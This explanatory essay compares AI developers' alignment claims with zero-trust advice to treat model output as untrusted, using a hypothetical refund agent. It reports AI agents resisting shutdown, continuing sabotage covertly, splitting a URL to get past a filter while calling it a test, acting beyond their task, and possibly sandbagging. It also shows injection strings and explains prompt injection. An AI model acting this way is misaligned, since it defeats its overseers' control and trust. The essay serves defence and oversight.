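# Alignment claims and the advice to trust no model output

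## Background: the advice, and what "untrusted" means

An alignment claim is a developer's published statement about how closely an AI model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, or about how much risk a mismatch poses. The companies that make these claims also publish security advice telling customers to build systems that stay safe even if the model behaves badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published both within a four-month period in 2026.

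In April, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that Claude Mythos Preview "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date", but added that it sometimes took concerning actions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May and reported that it showed misaligned behaviour, such as deception, much less often than Opus 4.7 and about as often as Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, according to The Next Web. Anthropic introduced it as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit".

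The security advice appeared on 27 May, close to the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide for companies that deploy agents and summarized its principle as "trust nothing, verify everything, and assume breach has already occurred". The announcement does not exempt Anthropic's own models. One reason Anthropic gives for the advice is that, with AI, attackers can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit in hours instead of months. The other is that agents choose tools and carry out long sequences of steps, and traditional access controls will not stop them from misusing permissions they legitimately hold.

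The guide is also marketing. The announcement ends by inviting readers to start using Claude Security, an Anthropic product. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, in the newsletter diffuser, dismissed the guide as a commercial because it named no authors or sources. That is a fair reason to put little weight on the guide alone, but the same rule appears in advice from a non-profit security foundation and six national cyber agencies, none of which sells a model.

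A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces text in response. On its own it can do nothing else. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as running commands or sending messages. The connection is ordinary software, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls a harness. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Alignment is the degree to which the model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It differs from ability, so a very capable model can be badly aligned, and good alignment doesn't prevent mistakes in arithmetic.

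### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop deploys an agent to handle complaints. A customer named O'Brien emails to say that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her 40 euros back. The agent responds with a single block of output containing her name, the order number, the refund amount and a short reply. The harness displays the reply on a web page in her account, puts her name into a database query that looks up her earlier refunds, and sends the order number and amount to the payment service to issue the refund. The output can do a different kind of harm in each of these places.

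When a web page displays the agent's reply, the browser cannot distinguish it from text that the shop's staff wrote, and it runs anything between script tags as a program. A script in the reply therefore runs in the reader's browser with the same rights as the shop's own page, which may be enough to change a delivery address or copy private data to a stranger. Engineers call this script injection, or cross-site scripting. It can happen without any bad intent on the model's part, because an attacker can put the script in a complaint and the model may quote the complaint in its reply.

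The standard check is output encoding. Just before sending the page, the shop's software replaces every character that has a special meaning in web pages with a code that displays as that character. The less-than sign that would have opened a script tag becomes `&lt;`, so the browser shows the script as text instead of running it.

Next, the database. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting the customer's name between two quotation marks:

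`SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE customer = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name, finds a stray word after it, and returns an error. This error is accidental, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness by signing an email with the name `x' OR '1'='1`. With that name pasted in, the query's condition is true for every row, since 1 always equals 1, and the query returns every customer's refunds. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases.

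Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query. They write the command in advance with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = ?`, and send the name separately. The database determines what the command means before it inserts the name, so no character in the name can alter the command. It treats both "O'Brien" and the attacker's string as names to search for, and finds refunds only for O'Brien.

Encoding special characters doesn't protect the payment service, which receives an order number and an amount. Both 40 and 400 are valid numbers, so the usual check is a limit on the amount. The payment service looks up what the customer paid for order 4417, rejects any larger refund, and perhaps sends anything above 50 euros to a member of staff. The agent could still refund the same lamp twice, or issue a thousand separate refunds of 40 euros for a total of 40,000, so the shop also needs to limit the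 total refunded for each order and each day.

All these checks have to run after the model, in or just before the system that receives the output, because the right treatment depends on where the text is going. For example, encoding that makes a reply safe for a web page would garble a name sent to a database.

### What OWASP and the cyber agencies advise

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, which many developers use as checklists. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers the failure to validate, clean or otherwise handle model output before passing it to other components. OWASP argues that people can control a model's output through what they put in its prompt, so a system that acts on the output gives them indirect access to the components behind the model. In the refund agent's case, anyone with the shop's email address has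 that access.

OWASP therefore advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach backend functions. This is a more ordinary precaution than "trust nothing" suggests. Web developers have long validated what visitors type into forms, without implying that the visitors are dishonest. The specific measures are also familiar. They include encoding output to suit its destination, using parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, and keeping logs that would reveal unusual patterns. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which restricts the scripts a browser may run and gives some protection if a script gets past the encoding. In the same entry, OWASP warns against putting model output directly into a command shell, a file path or an email template.

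Encoding can't fix two of OWASP's scenarios. In one, a chatbot's response goes unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. In the other, a chat feature lets users request database queries in ordinary language, and a user requests one that deletes every table. The model writes a valid query that does so. Placeholders don't help because the model wrote the entire command, so there is no fixed statement to insert a value into. OWASP's remedy is to scrutinise the query before it runs. The refund agent's designers could do better by giving the agent a database account without permission to delete, or by letting the model choose from a few prewritten queries and fill in only the order number.

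OWASP distinguishes output handling from overreliance, which means depending on the model's output to be accurate and appropriate. A shop that fully follows LLM05 can encode a message to O'Brien correctly and still tell her, falsely, that her order never existed.

The six agencies go further, telling organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly and plan deployments accordingly", and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This advice is in the conclusion of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom. It was published on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's announcement, *Careful Adoption of Agentic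 AI Services* (2026).

Besides attacks, the agencies list failures that begin inside the agent. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. Agents may also misread an ambiguous instruction, change their behaviour when an evaluation seems to be under way, or misrepresent what they have done to avoid being shut down. These are alignment failures by any ordinary definition, and the agencies include them in security planning alongside prompt injection, an attack in which instructions in the text a model reads divert it from its user's task.

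One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the refund agent. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. The company has added a third-party scheduling component with broad access, and it checks permissions only once, at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. The attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The damage happens because systems accepted a request based on where it came from, and it doesn't require any model to be misaligned or even mistaken.

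The agencies' scenarios are constructed, and the document gives no figures for how often agents fail in these ways. The advice is best read as a planning assumption that the agencies apply until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Until then, they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It is debatable whether the refund agent's task qualifies. An agent that can refund at most the price of a lamp looks low-risk, but the agencies name no threshold, and it is hard to call a database of customers' names and addresses non-sensitive. Months later, on 24 July, the day Anthropic released Opus 5, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations "should not assume these systems will always behave as intended".

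### What "untrusted" means

In engineering, output is untrusted when the system that receives it handles it safely without assuming that its source behaves well. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which an untrusted person is under suspicion.

To state the difference exactly, let *C* be the receiving component, *x* the model's output, and *G* the set of outputs that a well-behaved model would produce in the circumstances.

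- *C* treats the output as untrusted if *C* stays safe for every possible *x*.
- *C* trusts the output if *C* stays safe only as long as *x* belongs to *G*.

The pasted-together query counts as trusting its input because it is safe only for names without awkward characters, while the parameterised query is safe for every name. Both statements describe *C*. The model appears in the definition only as something *C* makes no assumption about, so "untrusted" is a rule for the receiving system and doesn't accuse the model of anything. If the shop replaces its model with a better-aligned one, *x* is more likely to fall in *G*, and the parameterised query works exactly as before.

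Treating output as hostile is a decision about what the system must withstand, and it doesn't require believing that the output is likely to be hostile. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a day and one in 100,000 carries an attack. An employee who believed every customer was an attacker would be wrong 99,999 times out of 100,000. The query must still handle each email as if it were an attack, because it receives only a string of characters and cannot distinguish attacks from ordinary emails. At that rate an attack arrives about every ten days, and an attacker who finds a string that works will use it more often.

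The system must withstand more than attacks. In its guidance for businesses, OpenAI asks for controls that "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". A refund of 400 euros on a 40-euro lamp could come from an injected instruction, a misplaced decimal point, or a model pursuing a goal of its own. The payment limit blocks the refund in all three cases, and nobody needs to establish the cause first.

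A trust boundary is the point in a system where data passes from an untrusted source to a trusted component, and it is where a check belongs. The refund agent has three such boundaries for its output, where data passes from the model to the web page, the database and the payment service. It has another for its input, where emails from strangers reach the model.

Security staff often use "untrusted" only for a model's inputs. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), a guide he wrote as Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton applies the word to anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or the open web. If an agent reads no such content, he considers the risk specific to agents close to zero. One of his own cases raises some doubt about that rule. Anthropic runs an agent that responds to production incidents. It could read internal logs,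 post in the company's chat system and draft documents, and Clinton's team considered all of its inputs to be inside the trust boundary. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human arrived. Then, without being told to and without any attack, it asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix.

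The outcome was harmless, and Anthropic has since made the arrangement routine. Clinton credits the controls on the agent's actions, which held. The agent could write only messages and new documents, and a person reviewed the code change before it went live. This is one anecdote from a company describing its own product, but it is a clear example of the unexpected behaviour the agencies have in mind, and a boundary drawn only around the inputs would not have covered it.

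"Trusted" has a technical sense that can mislead in the same way. Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure would break the system's security, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A database driver full of undiscovered bugs is trusted but not trustworthy, while a model that has never produced a bad refund may well be trustworthy even though the payment service does not trust it. An alignment claim is evidence about whether a model is trustworthy, whereas the advice to "trust nothing" concerns whether a system should rely on it.

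"Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude", by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a form of trust that fits this usage well. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while suspending the question of whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she climbs without thinking about it. Many philosophers instead tie trust to a belief in the other party's goodwill, which would make talk of trusting a rope a figure of speech. Unquestioning trust saves people's limited attention, but it leaves them badly exposed because they stop watching for failure. On Nguyen's account, withholding trust means only keeping the question open. A climber can inspect her rope before every ascent without suspecting that anything is wrong with it. Similarly, the shop that uses the refund agent keeps the question open by applying the amount limit to every payment.

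Zero trust began as an approach to securing computer networks. In older company networks, a firewall separated inside from outside, and machines on the inside accepted one another's requests with little further checking, so an intruder who took over one machine could often reach the rest. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the phrase "zero trust" around 2010 for designs that don't assume machines inside the firewall can be trusted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the approach in 2020 in its Special Publication 800-207, on the premise that no machine should be trusted implicitly because of its place on the network or who owns it. A component called a policy decision point grants or denies requests for access, and an enforcement point carries out the decision. OpenAI and the six agencies cite the NIST document, and ForkLog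 reports that Anthropic's guide also refers to it.

The refund agent shows why the idea carried over. It runs on the shop's own servers under the shop's own credentials, so a firewall that trusts internal traffic would let its requests through. Under zero trust, each system the agent uses checks those requests itself.

The "zero" is an exaggeration, however, because the shop still relies on whatever does the checking. NIST compares an access check to passenger screening at an airport. Screened passengers mix freely near the gates, and the aim is to keep such zones of implicit trust as small as possible. A shop that stops trusting its model relies instead on its encoding library, its database software and the code that enforces the payment limit. This is an improvement because engineers can read and test a few hundred lines of code for a payment limit far more thoroughly than they can a language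 model.

### Checks of form, permission and content

The word "verify" in Anthropic's slogan covers several activities, which differ in the knowledge they require and in how much they can guarantee.

A check of form tests whether the output has the right shape and is harmless as data in the place it is going. Examples include encoding, parameterised queries, and a rule that an order number must consist of digits. Such a check needs no knowledge of lamps, customers or refund policy. It can also be complete. For example, a correctly written parameterised query stops any name from changing the command.

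A permission check determines whether this agent may cause this effect, for this customer, now. The answer depends on records outside the output, such as who owns order 4417, what she paid, and how much the agent has already refunded today. The check guarantees a bound on the agent's effects, but nothing about what happens within that bound. If refunds are capped at 2,000 euros a day, the agent cannot lose the shop more than that in refunds on any day, whatever it produces.

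OpenAI uses the example of an invoice-processing agent to show that permissions cover more than amounts. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor may be approved and the price under the limit, but the agent's task was to process invoices, and renewing a contract commits the company to something new. OpenAI therefore wants to limit permissions to the agent's task and require separate approval for any new commitment. The agencies' support-desk scenario shows that a permission that was correct at start-up can be wrong an hour later.

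A content check is meant to establish whether the output is right. In this case, that means finding out whether the lamp arrived broken, whether the shop's policy covers it, and whether the reply to O'Brien is true. The output and a list of permissions aren't enough to settle these questions. Someone or something has to look at evidence, such as a photograph, the carrier's damage report or the customer's history. A content check can't provide a guarantee over all possible outputs, because its reliability depends on the evidence and the judgement behind it.

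Five outputs of the refund agent show how the checks divide the work:

| Output | Form | Permission | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that contains a script | stops it | no bearing | may catch it |
| A well-formed query for another customer's orders | passes it | stops it | may catch it |
| A refund of 400 euros on a 40-euro order | passes it | stops it | may catch it |
| A refund of 40 euros for a lamp that arrived intact | passes it | passes it | may catch it |
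| A polite reply that misstates the shop's returns policy | passes it | passes it | may catch it |

The published advice covers these columns unevenly. OWASP's entry is mostly about form, with some attention to permission, and OWASP covers content under a separate heading, overreliance. Zero trust as NIST described it is mainly about permission. Anthropic's guide appears to address all three, judging by *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a review by Pomerium, which sells access controls. Pomerium describes a series of increasingly strict measures that starts with filters for format and known patterns and, at the highest level, requires a fresh authorisation for every action. It also describes human approval as indispensable for consequential actions.

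The agencies address content most directly. To validate outputs, they recommend confirming critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check one another's work. They want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse before the agent takes them, and they insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is needed. Each of these measures takes far more work per output than encoding a less-than sign. An employee who spends three minutes on each complaint gets through 160 in an eight-hour day, and the shop in this example receives 10,000 emails.

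## What a claim of alignment asserts

The shop receives far more complaints than its staff can check, so a developer's assurance that the model is well aligned looks like permission to check fewer. Whether it is depends on what the developer has asserted. Published claims fall into four types:

- A comparative claim ranks a model against others, usually the developer's own earlier ones.
- A behavioural claim reports how often a model did something in a set of tests.
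- A dispositional claim describes what a model is inclined to pursue, for example that it has no harmful goals of its own.
- A risk-level claim rates how likely a model's misalignment is to contribute to a catastrophe.

The shop could drop its checks only if it had a guarantee that the agent would respond to every email as a well-behaved model would. None of the four types implies such a guarantee.

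### Comparative claims

Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date". If alignment is measured by the share of test conversations in which a model misbehaves, the claim means that this share is lower for Opus 5 than for earlier Claude models. It would be true whether the share had fallen from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 39%.

The ranking can also change with the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best aligned "by essentially all available measures". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a measure on which it did worse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the model did not start sabotaging research when testers simply gave it a task. When they gave it a transcript in which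 sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, covertly in most of those cases. Both results can be true, since a model may rarely start misbehaving and still be prone to continuing misbehavior already under way. An agent that works through long email threads could face either situation.

Customers also see only the models that a developer chose to release. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model release and cited a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026).

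Delaying a product is costly, so OpenAI's decision to delay counts in its favour. But holding models back on safety grounds can make comparative claims less informative. If a company holds back every model that does worse on alignment than its last release, each model it releases will be its best aligned so far, however small the improvement.

### Behavioural claims

Behavioural claims come with numbers. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a blog post, cites a 0.3% rate of attempted destructive behaviour for the final version of Mythos Preview. With rates this low, small improvements are hard to establish. If a later model scored 0.2%, Anthropic would need about 19,000 test cases per model to show with ordinary statistical confidence that the difference wasn't due to chance.

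The shop can't use even a precisely measured rate to predict how often its refund agent will misbehave unless its emails resemble Anthropic's test cases. Multiplying 0.3% by the shop's 10,000 daily emails gives 30 destructive attempts a day, but the 0.3% describes only the situations in which Anthropic measured it.

OpenAI has tried to close this gap by simulating deployment before a release, using about 1.3 million conversations. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicts that a behaviour will occur once in 1,000 messages, a typical error would put the true rate between about once in 670 and once in 1,500. That is accurate enough for planning, but the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If the refund agent writes one message for each email, a behaviour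 just below that rate would appear about every 20 days.

Some behavioural evidence comes from case studies. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes scenarios in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Case studies like these establish that a behaviour is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that it never happens, but they do not show how common it is in ordinary use.

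### Dispositional claims

A dispositional claim concerns the reasons for a model's behaviour. For example, a section heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". A coherent goal is one a model would pursue strategically across many situations. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain circumstances, so testers can miss it if they never create those circumstances.

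Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so the evidence for a claim of alignment is indirect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview argues partly from the model's continuity with earlier Claude models, which came from a similar development process and showed no sign of hidden goals over months of heavy use. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

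It also cites experiments in which its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, but small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic concedes that a model could, in principle, decide that it must not get caught and then behave well for many months. Good behaviour in use would not be evidence against this possibility. Anthropic considers it very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen clumsier failures first.

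Even if the claim is true and the refund agent has no harmful goals, it can still do harm while pursuing the shop's goals. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task. If O'Brien's order number were missing from the database, an agent like that might refund her 40 euros under another customer's order to close the complaint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among the causes of that year's break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

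### Better aligned and riskier

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and rated the overall risk from the model's misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". The two statements are consistent because the risk depends only partly on alignment.

A misaligned model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Better alignment makes such attempts rarer, while greater ability makes them more likely to succeed. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore at working around restrictions. In tests, it found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also used it more autonomously than any earlier model, which gave it more opportunities to do damage.

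The following figures are invented, but they show how the three changes combine:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Chance of a misaligned action per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Misaligned actions per month | 100 | 60 |
| Average damage per misaligned action | 100 euros | 1,000 euros |
| Expected damage per month | 10,000 euros | 60,000 euros |

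The newer model misbehaves at a fifth of the old rate and takes fewer misaligned actions in total, but the expected damage is six times as high. Wider use accounts for only part of the increase. If the newer model did the same million tasks as the older one, it would misbehave 20 times and cause 20,000 euros of damage, which is still double the older model's total. Expected damage rises whenever the number of tasks multiplied by the damage per misaligned action grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here that product grows thirtyfold, while the failure rate falls fivefold.

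Anthropic's own assessment doesn't multiply figures in this way, and it covers damage much worse than lost money. It looks at actions that greatly increase the chance of a later disaster, such as one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. It also excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse. If the refund agent misplaced a decimal point and paid O'Brien 400 euros, that wouldn't affect a "very low" rating.

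Anthropic took precautions that fit this reasoning. It held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use, its first such review for any model. It also withheld the model from general release, largely because of its cybersecurity abilities, and offered it only to partners for defensive work. In the system card, Anthropic warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misaligned action by significantly more advanced models.

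### How Anthropic argues for "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is the company's fullest case for a risk-level claim. It assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

The main worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on safety research, plant hidden flaws in code for a future model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic had considered six of the eight in April and has since added interference with research at other AI developers and interference with decisions in major governments.

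*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lays out the structure of the argument. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally in training into three kinds. It then estimates the risk from each by multiplying how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how likely safeguards are to fail. In simplified form, the estimates are:

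| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no estimate | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | included in Claim 4 | low (Claim 5) |

The first entry is "high" because Anthropic has seen its models misbehave. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes several cases from the report. In one, Anthropic accidentally placed several Mythos 5 agents in an environment where they had to share limited resources while solving mathematics problems. Some shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. In another, a Mythos 5 agent had been told not to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt,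 it split the web address into pieces to get past the filter, and its reasoning described the request as a harmless connection test.

For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that this behaviour is concerning but not catastrophic, because the models were only trying to do well at their assigned tasks. It admits that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. When it published the report, it had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

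Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. It does not appear in the table, but much of the table depends on it, because without it the absence of warning signs would mean very little.

An invented example shows how much the detection rate of a test matters. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden harmful goal. Suppose also that testing would expose such a goal 90% of the time and would never flag a model without one. If testers find nothing, the chance of a hidden goal drops to about 0.5%. If testing would expose the goal only half the time, the chance drops only to about 2.6%. If the model could hide the goal perfectly, the chance would remain 5% no matter how many tests it passed.

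Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It considers experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each enough to call such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of these models' training each support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic became less confident in the experiments after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July.

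Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are unlikely to fail together. Claim 1 is an explicit premise of the argument from earlier models. The alignment assessment also depends on it, since a model with strong covert capabilities could undermine the assessment. If Claim 1 is wrong, Anthropic loses much of its support for Claim 3 at once.

The case for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would need to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

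Claim 5 reverses this reasoning. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one and could then respond. Anthropic is less confident about customers' use of its models than about its own. It considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely, partly because there is less of the relevant use. If such harm does arise, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

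Anthropic again considers it only somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were pervasively misaligned without the company's knowledge (Claim 6). The remaining claims are that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough (Claim 7) and that the risk from someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low (Claim 8). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the last two unsatisfying. On its reading, the case for Claim 7 amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of other pathways.

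Anthropic names four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Any of the first three would weaken the inference from good test results to good behaviour, and the fourth would undermine Claim 4 in particular.

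The overall rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic attributed the change to greater overall uncertainty about how its models behave in cybersecurity settings. The change therefore mostly reflects reduced confidence, and Anthropic still thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low".

Even so, Anthropic's risk ratings got worse over the ten months after October 2025, while it announced better-aligned models. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

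### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published an outside assessment of this argument on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

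The reviewers were persuaded mainly by the models' limited capabilities, and less by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This follows from their doubts about the evidence. Even if tests cannot rule out that a model has bad goals, a reviewer can still conclude that it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe. But that reassurance, unlike good alignment, weakens as models become more capable.

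The "low" assessment also offers the shop little reassurance, because a model far too limited to take over an AI company's research without being caught may still be able to refund the wrong customer. On METR's reading, "low" mainly describes what the models cannot yet do, rather than how good their character is.

METR had cited a model's limited capabilities before, in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, given Opus 4's limited capabilities and METR's own experience with earlier models.

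The October review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the underlying data. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed in response to Anthropic's feedback.

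METR had much better access for its next review, which covered a different section of the same report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July.

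## Does the advice contradict the claims?

Security guidance tells the shop to distrust every output of a model that its developer calls well aligned. Stated as an argument, the apparent contradiction is this:

1. An aligned model does not produce harmful output.
2. Developers say their models are aligned.
3. The security advice tells engineers to treat all model output as harmful.

The developers' claims and the advice cannot both be right. The advice is right only if models produce harmful output, which aligned models would not do. If the models are aligned, as the developers claim, following the advice wastes money.

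The third premise mistakes a design rule for a belief: the shop can guard against harmful output without expecting much of it.

The second premise leaves out the qualifications, since no published ranking, failure rate or risk rating is a claim that a model is simply aligned. Even Anthropic's claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low implies that some misalignment exists.

Correcting these two premises doesn't fully refute the argument. If harmful output came only from misalignment, and misalignment were as rare as developers report, heavy checking would still look excessive. The dispute therefore depends on whether harmful output comes only from misalignment.

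### Good intentions and safe output

Suppose the shop receives a forged letter in Portuguese that appears to come from a supplier and asks for all future payments to go to a new bank account. A translator who wants what is best for the shop translates it accurately into English for the accounts department. A clerk who acts on her translation will still send the shop's money to a thief.

A perceptive translator might notice the fraud and attach a warning, which is a reason to hire good translators. But the forgery could match, word for word, a genuine letter from a supplier that has changed banks, and then no translator could tell them apart, however well-meaning or skilled in Portuguese. The clerk can do so by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The refund agent is in the translator's position whenever it quotes or summarises a customer's email.

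Now suppose an engineer needs the two prime factors of 8,051, and the only person who can supply them wants her project to fail. He answers 83 and 97. She multiplies them, gets 8,051, and confirms that both are prime, so she can use the answer safely whatever his motives. If he had said 79 and 101, she would have got 7,979 and rejected the answer.

He could still refuse to answer. If she asked a question with several acceptable answers, he could also choose the one that hurt her most. Her proof protects her here because a number has only one set of prime factors. A payment limit protects the shop less, since it also allows refunds for lamps that arrived intact.

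Whether a source is well-meaning or malicious therefore doesn't determine whether its output is safe to use, so the first premise is false as a general rule. The weaker claim that better alignment makes harmful output less frequent is plausible, though the size of the reduction depends on what causes the harm.

### Five causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a second model, instead of a person, decides whether to allow its riskier actions. A fifth cause lies outside the agent's model altogether: someone may swap or tamper with a component between the model and the system that acts on its output. The refund agent could go wrong in all five ways:

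| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent cannot find O'Brien's order, so it uses a manager's password from an old email to search another system |
| Honest mistake | It refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 |
| Prompt injection | A customer's email contains hidden instructions to refund all her past orders, and the agent obeys |
| Misaligned model | It hides complaints about itself so that the shop won't replace it |
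| Tampered component | It requests 40 euros, and a compromised library changes the amount to 400 |

Better alignment reduces the fourth cause by definition. Anthropic describes the standard case as an agent pursuing a goal of its own, and adds, "We don't currently see this in practice".

Honest mistakes depend mainly on an agent's ability and the information it has. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Alignment can help by making an agent more willing to ask. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. But an agent that is confident it has found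 the right job has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong.

Alignment gives only partial protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can make the injected text look like a legitimate request. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors for them and hires outside testers, but says that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

Improving a model does not protect its output from tampering after the model sends it. The payment service receives text that has passed through a network, several software libraries and the harness. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library with millions of daily downloads that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. According to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, the attack exposed training data from several major AI labs. Someone who controls such a library could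 also alter the model's output.

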